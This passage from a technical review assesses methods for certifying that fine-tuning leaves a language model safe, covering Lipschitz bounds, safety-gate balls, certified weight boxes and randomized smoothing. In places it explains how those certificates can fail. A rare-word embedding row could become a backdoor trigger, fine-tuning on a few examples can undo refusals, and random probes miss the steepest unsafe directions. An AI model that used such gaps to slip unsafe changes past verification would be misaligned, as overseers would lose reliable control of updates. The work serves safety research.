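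If only the last layer changes, the product disappears and the limit is $2\epsilon\|z_{K-1}\|_1$. This limit also applies to language models, whose last layer is normally a single matrix. With 4,096 inputs of average absolute size 1 and $\epsilon$ = 0.001, the margin between two tokens can shift by 8.2, enough to multiply the ratio of their probabilities by about 3,600.

Fine-tuning can come close to this worst case, for example when a customer trains only the last layer on one repeated prompt with one target next token. The gradient for each token's row is a multiple of the same input vector, and its signs don't change from step to step. As long as the target token remains unlikely, Adam moves each relevant weight by almost the full learning rate in exactly the direction that shifts the margin most. A better proof therefore couldn't make the limit much smaller for this job.

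### Attention, layer normalization and very large constants

Standard self-attention, which transformers use, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Each token's vector produces a query and a key, and the model multiplies queries by keys to set how much each token draws on the others. This product grows with the square of the vectors' size, so its slope has no upper limit if the vectors can be arbitrarily large.

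Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies by learned gains. This limits the size of the vectors entering attention, which gives attention a finite Lipschitz constant. But dividing by a small standard deviation amplifies differences between inputs. The slope can reach the largest gain divided by $\sqrt\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is here a small number that prevents division by zero. With the common setting of $\epsilon$ = 0.00001 and a gain of 1, the maximum slope is about 316. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 24 layer normalizations inside its 12 layers in the version discussed below. At these settings, multiplying their worst-case slopes alone gives about 10<sup>60</sup>.

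A developer could instead train a network to have small Lipschitz constants. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) removed layer normalization, modified attention and the connections between layers, and limited the spectral norms of the weight matrices throughout training. Accuracy in the table is the share of next tokens in held-out text that a model predicts correctly. The Shakespeare and web figures aren't comparable with each other.

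| Transformer and text | Proved Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million weights, Shakespeare | below 2 | 60% |
| 145 million weights, web text | below 10 | 21.2% |
| 145 million weights, web text | 10<sup>264</sup> | 39.4% |
| Ordinary model, same web text | none | 39.4% |

These bounds limit the effect of changing the input, but they also matter for weight changes, because the input constant of the later layers multiplies the effect of changing an early layer. With a constant of 10<sup>264</sup>, the bound guarantees that the output stays within 1 of its original value only if the input changes by less than 10<sup>-264</sup>, which is too small for 32-bit arithmetic to represent. With a constant below 10, the guarantee is informative, but accuracy drops by almost half, so no provider could sell the model as a substitute for the ordinary one.

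The bound of 10<sup>264</sup> also seems to have little to do with how the network behaves. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the network's largest internal activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. Newhouse and colleagues composed the bound component by component for simplicity. Tighter methods exist, although computing the exact Lipschitz constant is computationally hard. The same approach gave a small image classifier a bound of 15.2 at 45% accuracy, compared with 7,618.8 for an ordinarily trained classifier with the same accuracy. Getting such a reduction at the size of a language model remains an open problem.

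Newhouse and colleagues trained most of their networks with Muon, an optimizer that also helps with the first link of the chain. It gives each matrix update a known maximum spectral norm, equal to the learning rate $\eta$. After $T$ steps without weight decay, $\|U_i\|$ is therefore at most $\eta T$, whatever the training data. In the 100-step example, this bound would be 0.001, compared with 4.1 for Adam. The practical gain would be smaller because the two optimizers need different learning rates to learn the same amount.

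### A ball around GPT-2

Instead of multiplying norms, one can measure how quickly a model's safety score changes with its weights. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, proposes a gate for systems that repeatedly modify their own weights. It accepts a change only if the new weights lie within a ball around a model already known to be safe. The ball's radius is $r=m/L$, where the margin $m$ is the gap between the safe model's score and the safety threshold, and $L$ is a Lipschitz constant for the score with respect to the weights. Any model within the ball differs from the safe model in score by less than $Lr=m$, so it can't cross the threshold. Checking a new model requires only the distance between its weights and the safe model's.

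The proof is correct if $L$ is an upper limit on the slope throughout the ball. Scrivens tested the idea on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, with rank-4 LoRA adapters on the attention layers. The adapters had 147,456 trainable weights, and training ran for 30 steps on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

Safety here is measured by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. After training, perplexity on held-out text was 16.3, and a model counted as safe if its perplexity stayed below 32.6. Perplexity is smooth, which makes it convenient for testing the mechanism, but it has little to do with refusals. GPT-2 had no refusal training, and a model could keep its perplexity on Wikipedia text while learning to answer harmful requests. The ball also surrounds the trained adapter, whereas a provider would need a ball around the original model.

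To estimate $L$, Scrivens changed the adapter along 100 random directions at seven distances and multiplied the result by a safety factor of 5, which gave $L$ = 0.168. The margin $m$ was 16.31, so $m/L$ is about 97. The reported radius is only 2.53 because Scrivens chose to cap it at half the length of the adapter's weight vector. Any $L$ up to about 6.4 would have given the same radius. Without the cap, the radius would have been about 19 times the weight vector's length.

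Scrivens tested 50 random points inside the ball and 100 outside it. All 50 inside were safe, as were 92 of those outside. The eight unsafe points all lay more than 1.5 radii from the centre. If any of them lay within 97 units (38 radii) of the centre, then perplexity rose faster than 0.168 per unit between the centre and that point, and the uncapped ball would have contained unsafe models.

The largest loss of margin among the samples inside the ball was 0.05. With $L$ = 0.168 and a radius of 2.53, the Lipschitz bound allowed a change of 0.43, more than eight times as much. A bound is tight if some model nearly reaches it, and none of the samples did, so the result does not support Scrivens's conclusion that the bound is tight. It shows only that random changes of this size barely affect perplexity.

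### Why random probes miss the worst direction

The gap between random and worst-case changes, described earlier, is large in a space with 147,456 dimensions. If perplexity rises with slope 1 along a single direction, a random probe typically has a slope of only 1/384. The largest slope from 100 probes would be about 0.007, and multiplying it by 5 would give an estimate of 0.035, which is about 28 times too low.

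More probes wouldn't fix this. For the safety factor of 5 to be enough, at least one probe would have to measure at least a fifth of the steepest slope, and the chance of that is below 10<sup>-1,000</sup> per probe. Testing points inside the ball wouldn't fix it either. Fifty safe samples show, with 95% confidence, that less than about 6% of the ball is unsafe under the sampling distribution used, but a training run could still lead directly to the unsafe part. Computing the gradient would find the steepest direction at the centre, but a proof also has to bound the slope at every other point in the ball.

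Scrivens acknowledges that the GPT-2 guarantee depends on the estimate of $L$. The radius is also modest for the training it would have to cover. If the 30 steps used Adam at the stated learning rate of 0.0005, they could have moved the adapter by up to about 5.8, more than twice the radius.

### A closed formula for LoRA

The same paper offers a formula meant to replace the estimate with a proof. For layer $k$ of a transformer with LoRA on its attention matrices,

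$$L_k\ \le\ \frac{\|\gamma_k\|}{\sqrt{\epsilon}}\cdot\frac{\max\|W_v\|}{\sqrt{d_k}}\cdot\sqrt{2\,n_{\text{proj}}},$$

where $\gamma_k$ holds the layer-normalization gains, $W_v$ is the attention matrix that produces the values passed between tokens, $d_k$ is the size of each attention head and $n_{\text{proj}}$ is the number of matrices with adapters. For GPT-2's dimensions Scrivens reports $L_k$ = 142.5, a radius of 0.00018 per layer and room for 3.5 training steps. For a 28-layer architecture of the Qwen-7B type, the radius is 0.00011, enough for 2.3 steps.

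Even these small radii don't follow from the derivation. It starts from an inequality that includes the norm of the key matrix, the squared length of the layer's input and the size of the LoRA factors, but the final formula omits all three without explanation. In GPT-2, the squared input length is about 768 when the gains are 1.

The derivation also correctly multiplies each layer's effect by the constants of all later layers. But the reported radii for all four architectures equal $0.3/(K L_k)$ to the printed precision, where $K$ is the number of layers, so they don't include those factors. If each later layer of GPT-2 could only double a difference, including the factors would shrink the radius 341-fold, to about 0.0000005 (calculated here).

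The step counts also depend on each step having length 0.00005, which is what gradient descent gives at that learning rate when the gradient has length 1. An Adam step at the same learning rate moves each weight by about 0.00005. LoRA's first step moves only the 9,216 weights of $B$ in each layer, so the step in each layer has length 0.0048. That is more than 25 times the 0.00018 radius, so a single step would overshoot it.

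### Analytical constants for small controllers

The more ambitious claims for unconditional certificates concern much smaller networks. Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, studied recurrent networks with 84 to 17,408 weights that steer a simulated robot past three circular obstacles. The safety margin is the robot's smallest distance from an obstacle over a fixed set of journeys. For each network size, the study gives two Lipschitz constants, one estimated from random changes and one derived analytically.

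| Weights | Estimated $L$ | Analytical $L$ | Radius from estimate | Analytical radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 7.64 | 53.6 | 0.0629 | 0.0090 |
| 768 | 9.32 | 560.3 | 0.0511 | 0.00085 |
| 5,760 | 7.19 | 2,223 | 0.0529 | 0.00017 |
| 17,408 | 8.50 | 6,533 | 0.0238 | 0.00003 |

The estimates hardly change with size, while the analytical constant grows about 120-fold. The constant is 7 times the estimate at 84 weights and nearly 770 times at 17,408. Some of this gap may come from slack in the analysis, and some from steep directions that the random changes missed. The GPT-2 adapter has about eight times as many weights as the largest controller, so the trend is discouraging for language models.

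The analytical constants may also not be fully proven. Scrivens derives them from an equation for the controller's sensitivity along its original path. Such an equation normally gives the slope at one setting of the weights, and the brief derivation doesn't show how much the slope can change across the ball. A cruder bound avoids this problem but grows exponentially with the length of the path. For a 240-weight controller, it was 3,227, compared with 112 from the sensitivity equation.

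Scrivens also reports a case where estimated constants failed. In an experiment with a simulated arm that had to avoid two obstacles, the gate used constants estimated from random changes and multiplied by 2.5. It made no errors on four of the five random seeds, but on the fifth it accepted six unsafe controllers in 400 checks. A valid Lipschitz constant would have prevented all six errors.

### Moving the ball during training

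Since one ball covers so little training, Scrivens proposes chaining several. The system trains inside the first ball, picks the best model it found and tests that model's safety in full. If the model passes, the system computes a new margin and constant and draws the next ball around it. On a simulated arm without obstacles, ten successive balls let the controller move about 17 times as far as the first ball's radius. The margin can run out, though, and for the arm it fell from 0.357 to 0.050 over the ten balls.

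A fine-tuning service would need to compute a single ball around the original model only once to cover every customer. A chain applies to only one customer's job and needs new safety tests along the way, so it can't be more reliable than those tests. It can still save money by showing when a test is unnecessary.

Scrivens tried chaining on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7.6-billion-parameter model, during 200 steps of LoRA training with about 1.26 million trainable weights. The test was ten adversarial prompts. The estimated constants added up to 90.59, and the radius was 0.0110. The model stayed within the current ball for 158 steps. The other 42 triggered the test, and the model passed each time. Testing took about 21 minutes, compared with 100 minutes if the test had been run after every step.

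Over the run, the adapter moved 2.583, or 234 times the radius. Forty-two moves of at most 0.0110 add up to about 0.46 at most. Unless the radius applies to each layer separately and the displacement to the whole adapter, most of the movement must have come from steps that left the ball, where the ten prompts were the only safeguard against an unsafe model.

In a second run with 50 prompts, by contrast, the ball accepted 151 steps, but 20 of the other 49 models failed the test, as did the final model, with a score of 0.98. A gate that always went back to the last approved model should have ended with a safe one, so either training continued from rejected models or the estimated constant was too low.

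The margin is also a problem. The radius of 0.0110 is 1.0 divided by 90.59, and 1.0 appears to be the share of prompts passed. With that margin, a model inside the ball could pass almost none of the prompts, yet a score of 0.98 counted as unsafe in the 50-prompt test. For a property that a single bad answer violates, the margin would have to be about 0.02, which would make the radius 50 times smaller.

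### From a weight bound to the unsafe rate

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, carry the argument through to the share of harmful answers. They retrained VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model with about 3.1 billion weights, to make it safer, and its unsafe rate fell from 15.4% to 9.9% on held-out prompts. At each step their method tries 30 randomly altered copies of the model, moves the weights towards the better-scoring ones and then pulls them slightly back towards the starting point:

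$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\alpha g_t-\alpha\lambda(\theta_t-\theta_0).$$

Here $g_t$ is the direction of the update, α is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the pull. If no $g_t$ is longer than Γ and αλ is between 0 and 1, the weight distance never exceeds Γ/λ, however many steps training takes. This limit is useful to a provider because without the pull, the limit grows with every step.

The second half of the argument assumes that the unsafe rate $R$ has a Lipschitz constant $L$ in the region between the two models. Then

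$$|R(\theta_T)-R(\theta_0)|\ \le\ L\,\|\theta_T-\theta_0\|\ \le\ L\,\Gamma/\lambda.$$

Latif and colleagues estimated neither $L$ nor Γ, and they state that the result is "not a safety certificate". It limits improvement in safety as much as deterioration. They also point out that $L$ may not exist if the model always picks its most likely token, because a tiny weight change can then switch the answer from a refusal to compliance. If the model samples tokens at random, the unsafe rate changes smoothly, but possibly very fast.

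Their settings allow a rough estimate of Γ. They standardize the 30 scores at each step, which gives $g_t$ a length of about $\sqrt{d/30}$, or roughly 10,000, where $d$ is the number of weights. With λ = 10 and the 150 steps behind their chosen model, the limit on weight distance is about 540. To guarantee that the unsafe rate moves by no more than 10 percentage points, $L$ would have to be below 0.0002 per unit of distance. The ten-example attack on Llama-2-7b-Chat raised its harmful-response rate by about 50 points within a distance of 20. The average slope for that model was therefore at least 0.025, more than 100 times the 0.0002 that the guarantee allows.

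## Certified regions of weight space: the Provably Safe Model Updates method

In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) search for large regions of weight space with a separate limit for each weight, and verify them with interval arithmetic, without estimating a Lipschitz constant. Such a region can be wide for weights the model is insensitive to and narrow for the others. A ball allows the same distance in every direction, so the steepest direction limits its size.

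### A guarantee for any data and any training algorithm

The method starts from a score φ(θ, x, y) that measures how badly a model with weights θ does on input x when the right answer is y. Lower is better, and in the experiments φ is one minus accuracy. An update mechanism $M$ is any procedure that takes the current weights and a dataset $D'$ and returns a weight change. It is δ-safe if

$$\text{for every } D':\quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\varphi(\theta_0+M(\theta_0,D'),x,y)\big]\le\delta.$$

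$P$ is the distribution of inputs on which the model must keep its old behaviour. For a fine-tuning service, $P$ might be a distribution of harmful requests, with φ equal to 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and δ equal to 0.02. "Every $D'$" includes datasets that an attacker designed. The definition doesn't require the model to learn anything from $D'$, so a mechanism that leaves the model unchanged is δ-safe as long as the original model meets the limit.

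A locally invariant domain (LID) is a connected region of weight space that contains θ0 and in which every point meets the same limit. Any update mechanism becomes δ-safe if the provider projects its result onto the region, which means replacing the proposed weights with the nearest ones inside. For a box, with a lower limit $\ell_i$ and an upper limit $u_i$ for each weight, this is just clipping:

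$$\theta_i\ \leftarrow\ \min\big(\max(\theta_i,\ell_i),\,u_i\big).$$

The provider can clip the weights to the box after every step, so that training adapts to the limits, or once at the end. The proof covers every point in the box, so it holds whatever data, optimizer or learning rate produced the weights. The box itself limits how far the weights can move, so the provider no longer has to derive a distance from the training settings. The guarantee also holds when jobs run in sequence, if each job clips to the same box around θ0.

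Boxes also suit Adam. A box that let every weight move by up to 0.001 would contain nearly everything that the earlier hundred-step Adam job could produce, although its corners are at a Euclidean distance of 87 from the centre. Boxes suit LoRA less well, because clipping the entries of $BA$ one by one generally destroys its low rank, and the service could then no longer store the result as a small adapter. It could instead limit the entries of $A$ and $B$ and use those limits to calculate bounds on the entries of $BA$.

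### Interval bound propagation by hand

To show that a box is safe, one needs limits on the network's output that hold for every weight setting inside it. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes them layer by layer. Take a network with two inputs, one hidden unit with ReLU and one output, and give it the input (2, 1). The box allows the first weight to lie in [0.9, 1.1], the second in [−0.6, −0.4] and the output weight in [0.9, 1.1]. Before ReLU, the hidden unit lies in

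$$2\cdot[0.9,\,1.1]+1\cdot[-0.6,\,-0.4]=[1.8,\,2.2]+[-0.6,\,-0.4]=[1.2,\,1.8].$$

ReLU changes nothing here, because both limits are positive. Multiplying by the output weight gives

$$[1.2\cdot0.9,\ 1.8\cdot1.1]=[1.08,\,1.98].$$

The weights at the centre of the box give an output of 1.5. If a positive output means "refuse", every network in the box refuses this input.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a faster version for whole matrices, which stores each interval as a centre and a radius. In the last step it gives 1.5 ± (1.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1), or [1.02, 1.98]. This interval is slightly wider than necessary but still sound. The method takes at most four times as much computation as running the network normally.

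A classifier has one output per class. The worst case for an example combines the lower limit on the correct class's output with the upper limits on all the others. If the correct class still has the highest output, every model in the box classifies that example correctly. The certified accuracy is the share of examples that pass this test.

IBP loses information when the same quantity reaches the output by two routes. Suppose the next layer copies the hidden value above into two units and the output subtracts one copy from the other. The true output is always 0, but IBP treats the copies as independent, so it subtracts [1.2, 1.8] from [1.2, 1.8] and gets [−0.6, 0.6].

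### Searching for a useful box

A box that contains only θ0 is always valid and allows no fine-tuning. The method therefore looks for the largest box, described by its limits α, that IBP can still verify on $n$ examples:

$$\max_\alpha\ |T(\alpha)|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varphi_{\text{IBP}}(T(\alpha),x_i,y_i)\le\delta.$$

Here $|T(\alpha)|$ is the size of the box and $\varphi_{\text{IBP}}$ is the worst score that IBP allows for an example. The search turns the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ:

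$$L(\alpha,\lambda)=|T(\alpha)|+\lambda\Big(\delta-\frac1n\sum_i\varphi_{\text{IBP}}(T(\alpha),x_i,y_i)\Big).$$

The search alternates between two updates. One changes the limits α in the direction that raises $L$. The other raises λ when the box violates the constraint and lowers λ, though never below zero, when the constraint is satisfied with slack. Accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so the search instead uses the probability the model assigns to the correct class.

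This search can end with a box that breaks the limit, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues evaluate the finished box again with IBP, this time using true accuracy. The result is the certificate. The earlier steps can be heuristic because only this last computation has to be sound. A bad search can produce a small or useless box, but it can't make the certificate false.

The largest box is often not the most useful one. In a run of 1,000 iterations, the box was still growing at the end, but the boxes that let the model learn a second task best had appeared early. The search seems to enlarge the box by widening the limits of weights that hardly affect the output while narrowing the limits of those that a new task would need. The software therefore saves the box at regular intervals and certifies each saved copy. During later training, it projects the weights onto the closest saved box or onto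 the one that gives the lowest loss on the current batch.

The search can also freeze some weights at their original values. Without knowledge of future tasks, a natural choice is to freeze the weights that matter most to the old task. If a small sample of the next task is available (a lookahead buffer), the search can instead leave unfrozen the weights that matter to that task. The table shows accuracy on a second pair of handwritten digits after training inside the box, averaged over 15 random seeds. The weights were ranked by importance using a measure called synaptic intelligence.

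| Data used to rank the weights | Share of weights frozen | Accuracy on the new task |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 20% |
| old task | 5% | 39% |
| old task | 50% | 14% |
| next task | 50% | 37% |
| next task | 82.5% | 73% |
| next task | 95% | 7% |

The standard deviations range from 11 to 24 points for the five rows with frozen weights, so the 5% row is weak evidence of a gain. The gain from lookahead data is large but depends heavily on freezing the right share of weights. A provider could prepare several boxes from typical customer tasks. Ranking weights by importance to safety may be harder in a language model. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) reports that the supposed safety regions found with different datasets overlap too little to identify a common set. An unstable ranking could make a box less useful, but the certificate would remain valid.

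### How many examples a certificate needs

The IBP limit holds for the examples in the sample, whereas the definition of a δ-safe mechanism concerns the whole distribution $P$. For scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality bridges the gap. If the $N$ examples are independent draws from $P$, then with probability at least 1 − β the true average exceeds the sample average by no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}.$$

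For 1,000 examples and 99% confidence, this is √(4.605/2,000), or about 0.048. To certify a failure rate of at most 5%, the provider can tolerate only two failures in the 1,000 examples, and any example that IBP cannot verify counts as a failure. The provider should apply the inequality to these worst-case scores, not to the scores of one tuned model. The worst-case scores depend only on the box and the example, so a single application covers every model in the box.

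A correction of 0.048 is about 480 times as large as a failure rate of one in 10,000. A sample of 1,000 has only a 10% chance of containing even one input from a group that rare, so the earlier problem with rare requests remains. The Clopper–Pearson bound, used in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026), helps to some extent. It is calculated from the exact probability of each possible number of failures, and is much tighter when there are few failures. The table compares the two bounds for a sample with no failures, at 99% confidence (figures calculated here).

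| Bound | Limit from 1,000 examples | Examples needed for a limit of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 4.8% | about 230 million |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.46% | about 46,000 |

Even 46,000 examples would be enough only if IBP verified every one. Sampling dangerous inputs directly is more practical. The guardrail study does this by computing its bound on malicious examples alone. The bound then limits the share of malicious requests that get through, however rare such requests are in ordinary traffic. It gives no guarantee against attackers who search for prompts that work.

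No correction is necessary if the requirement concerns a finite list, such as the harmful-response rate on a fixed set of requests, and the provider checks every item. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies this approach to small simulated agents. In one task, Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a four-by-four grid without falling into holes, then learns a second grid with the holes in different places. The method lists every position from which some move is unsafe and computes a box of weights within which the agent's preferred move is safe at every listed position. The table shows averages over ten seeds. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is a common method that penalises changes to important weights.

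| Training on the second grid | Dangerous positions handled safely, first grid | Safe journeys, first grid | Reward, second grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 1.00 |
| EWC | 94% | 60% | 1.00 |
| Clipped to the certified box | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

Here the guarantee did not reduce performance on the new task, although on an eight-by-eight grid the clipped agent did slightly worse than the others. The guarantee assumes that the agent always takes its most probable action.

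Anisimov and colleagues also handle positions where several moves are safe, just as several different words can open a language model's refusal. If $n$ options are safe, the method requires their combined probability to exceed $n/(n+1)$. At least one safe option then has a probability above $1/(n+1)$, and the unsafe options together have less than that, so the most probable option must be safe.

### Choosing the box and certifying it on the same data

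Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the box was fixed before the sample was drawn. If the search uses the same examples, it can stretch the box in directions those examples fail to test, and the sample average will look better than the true average.

Language models are an extreme case because each token has its own row of weights in the first layer, which has no effect on prompts without that token. If a rare word appears nowhere in the sample, the search can widen the limits on its row indefinitely without changing the result on the sample. (Some models reuse these weights in the output layer, which would restrict them.) The finished box then includes models in which the rare word acts as a trigger, much like the one Qi and colleagues trained into GPT-3.5 Turbo. A fresh sample would still give the provider a correct average, because any prompt containing such a word would count as a failure.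 But words too rare to appear in either sample could still be triggers, and the provider would have to freeze their rows to rule this out.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe their evaluation set as held out during training. However, their algorithm uses the same sample for training and then for the box search, and they describe no other sample for the final certificate. If the experiments followed the algorithm, the certificates are sound for the examples used, but they are not proven to extend to the whole distribution.

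The fix is to use one sample for training and searching, and a second, untouched until the box is final, for certifying. The guardrail study splits its data this way and keeps a third part for the final evaluation.

Saving several boxes requires another adjustment because each could pass by luck. The standard remedy is to fix the candidates before drawing the sample, then divide the permitted error probability by the number of candidates. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) proves that this works for a related problem. In the language experiments, saving a box every 20 iterations over 700 iterations would give 35 boxes. The Hoeffding correction for 1,000 examples would then rise only from 0.048 to 0.064.

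### Experiments on digits, images and text classifiers

Most of the experiments concern forgetting. A model learns several tasks in turn, and the certificate guarantees a minimum accuracy on the earlier ones. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues plot the certified accuracies but do not list the values.

For Split-MNIST, "Provably Safe Model Updates" divided the ten handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each and averaged results over 100 runs. The network had two small convolutional layers and one dense layer, with fewer than 100,000 weights, all of which could move within the box. When the model was given the task each image belonged to, all the methods did well. In the two harder settings, where it wasn't, average accuracy fell as tasks accumulated. The certified method remained competitive with EWC and other uncertified methods. Storing up to 15,000 old examples to recompute the box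 along the way improved the results considerably.

The computation was fast at this size. Learning two tasks took 43 seconds on average, including 13 for the box, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training.

The Split-CIFAR10 experiments used small colour photographs and a larger network, ResNet18, with about 11 million weights. The researchers trained the whole network on the first task but updated only the final linear layer on later ones. That layer has about 5,000 weights, or 0.05% of the total. (The appendix instead describes a small multi-layer classifier on top of ResNet18.) When every task was to tell animals from vehicles and only the kinds of animal and vehicle changed, the method was more accurate than the uncertified ones. Its guaranteed accuracy was lower than the accuracy the uncertified methods achieved in practice, as expected of a worst-case limit.

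The language experiments use embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers and do not generate text. The researchers took frozen embeddings from five models, including OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, and trained a linear layer on them to recognise hate speech in the Jigsaw dataset. They computed a box for this layer and then fine-tuned the layer inside it on five other hate-speech datasets. A similar experiment adapted an English sentiment classifier to other languages.

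In both experiments, Provably Safe Model Updates reports informative lower limits on the original task's balanced accuracy, a measure that gives each class equal weight. Performance on the new task often fell only slightly. This drop is harder to judge for hate speech, because the baseline used only one of the five embedding models, M2-BERT. When a classifier built on another model beats the baseline, better embeddings may be the reason.

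These experiments certify which of a few labels a classifier chooses, not the text that a language model generates. In the language experiments, every weight of the underlying model stays fixed and the classifier is a single linear layer. This is the easiest case for IBP because each weight affects the output by only one route, so the limits are exact for each example and no later layers loosen them. The results therefore give little indication of how large a box the method could certify for the inner layers of a language model.

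Certifying text would take many more comparisons. If the model always picks its most likely token, a provider could certify a refusal one token at a time by checking that the intended token scores higher than every other token throughout the box. Certifying a 20-token refusal to each of 100 requests would take 2,000 checks, each against a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 tokens. If the model samples its tokens at random, as chat services usually do, the provider would need limits on token probabilities instead.

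### Why early layers freeze

In a deep network, each layer receives an interval from the previous layer and widens it. Write $r_k$ for the radii of the intervals after the matrix multiplication in layer $k$, $W_k$ for the matrix at the centre of the box, $\rho_k$ for how far each of its entries may move, and $z_{k-1}$ and $s_{k-1}$ for the centres and radii of the intervals entering the layer. Then

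$$r_k=|W_k|\,s_{k-1}+\rho_k\,|z_{k-1}|+\rho_k\,s_{k-1}.$$

The first term causes the loosening because it uses the absolute values of the weights, so positive and negative contributions never cancel as they would in the real network. An interval from an early layer passes through this term in every later layer, so it grows exponentially, like the norm products discussed earlier.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) calculates how loose the limits become in a two-layer linear network with random weights and an uncertain input. At a width of 500, the true range of the output is on average about 5.6% of the range IBP gives. This ratio is inversely proportional to the square root of the width and falls exponentially with depth. These results are for intervals on inputs, but an interval on an early weight produces an interval on the next layer's input, so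 the limits loosen in the same way.

The search keeps the early layers' limits very narrow, because widening them even slightly uses up the whole allowance at the output. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that the early layers of a sufficiently deep network are effectively frozen. Their claim that the method can accommodate arbitrarily large models is therefore true only in a limited sense. A provider can always compute a sound box for a large model, but customers may be able to change little more than its last layer.

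Transformers add further difficulties. The method assumes activation functions that never decrease. Many language models use functions that dip slightly before rising, but limits can be computed for these too. Attention and layer normalization, which made the Lipschitz constants so large, can also make the intervals very wide.

### The forerunner InterContiNet

The idea of guaranteeing behaviour throughout a box of weights is older than Provably Safe Model Updates. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) defines a maximal safe set of weights and uses boxes inside it to bound the probability that a randomly drawn network is safe. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a training method called InterContiNet.

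InterContiNet starts with a wide interval for each weight. It trains the centres of these intervals on the first task, then shrinks their radii until the worst-case accuracy reaches a chosen fraction of the actual accuracy. The intervals for each later task must lie inside the previous ones, so earlier guarantees still hold. In one run, the network reached 95.3% accuracy on its first task, and with the fraction set to 95%, its accuracy on that task could not fall below about 90.5%.

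These guarantees were often much lower than the accuracy actually measured. With the fraction set to 5%, accuracy on the first task stayed above 90% throughout training. On CIFAR-10, Wołczyk and colleagues set the fraction to 10%, so the guaranteed accuracy was at most 10%, below the 50% that random guessing gets on a two-class task. The method's measured accuracy averaged 72.6% when the model knew the task, but the guarantee provided no useful support for that result.

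The radii were also hard to train. Their best learning rates in the three CIFAR-10 settings were 0.1, 10<sup>-10</sup> and 10<sup>-20</sup>, which Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues attribute to the looseness of IBP. Wołczyk and colleagues note that they computed the guarantees on training data, and that the method can't handle batch normalization, a common image-network component whose statistics change during training. ResNet18 contains batch normalization, but updating only its last layer avoids the problem.

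The newer method expands a box around a finished model instead of shrinking one during training, so a provider can apply it to a model that somebody else trained. In the Split-MNIST timing test, computing the safe region took 13 seconds, compared with 52 for InterContiNet. Another successor, *HINT* (2024), uses a second network to generate the weight intervals. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues left HINT out of their comparison because nothing strictly limits how the second network's weights may change, so they do not consider its guarantees strictly sound.

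### Proposed uses and medical devices

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that a model's publisher could let outsiders fine-tune it on the condition that the weights stay within a certified box. A hosted service could enforce this condition by clipping the weights itself, but for a downloaded model it would only be a contractual term. They also propose using boxes for urgent updates, when an operator has to fix a vulnerability quickly and cannot take the model offline for a full re-evaluation.

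Medical devices are their most concrete example, because regulation already provides for approving changes in advance. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer of an AI-enabled device can describe planned modifications when it first applies to market the device. The plan also covers how the manufacturer will develop and validate the changes, and their likely impact. If the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer needs no new submission for each change described in it. Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) notes that some modifications still require a new submission.

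A certified box could support such a plan. For example, a hospital might adapt an image classifier to a new scanner with a guarantee that accuracy on images from the old scanner stays above a stated minimum. Classifiers in such devices can be small and may need only their last layer retrained, so they suit the method better than language models do. But the agency asks for reasonable assurance of both safety and effectiveness, and the certificate covers only images from the old scanner. The manufacturer would still have to test the updated classifier on images from the new one.

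## A bound from adding random noise to the weights of Qwen2.5-7B

Interval bounds loosen at every layer because the proof tracks a weight change through the whole network. Randomised smoothing avoids this by treating the network as a black box. The provider runs the model with random noise added to its weights, and a general property of Gaussian noise limits how quickly the model's average behaviour can change as its weights change. *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to all 7.6 billion weights of Qwen2.5-7B. The resulting bound holds for every fine-tune within a stated weight distance, whatever the training data, and needs no special treatment of attention or layer normalization.

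### Safety basins

The method works only if a model still behaves well with noise in its weights. Peng and colleagues studied this in *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) and introduced the term "safety basin" for the region around an aligned model in which random weight changes leave its safety largely intact. *AsFT* (2025) gives a formal definition. Take two random directions $\hat d_1$ and $\hat d_2$ of length 1, and let $S$ be the attack success rate, another name for the harmful-response rate. The basin is the set of pairs (α, β), within chosen limits, for which

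$$S(\theta_0+\alpha\hat d_1+\beta\hat d_2)\ \le\ S_{\text{threshold}}.$$

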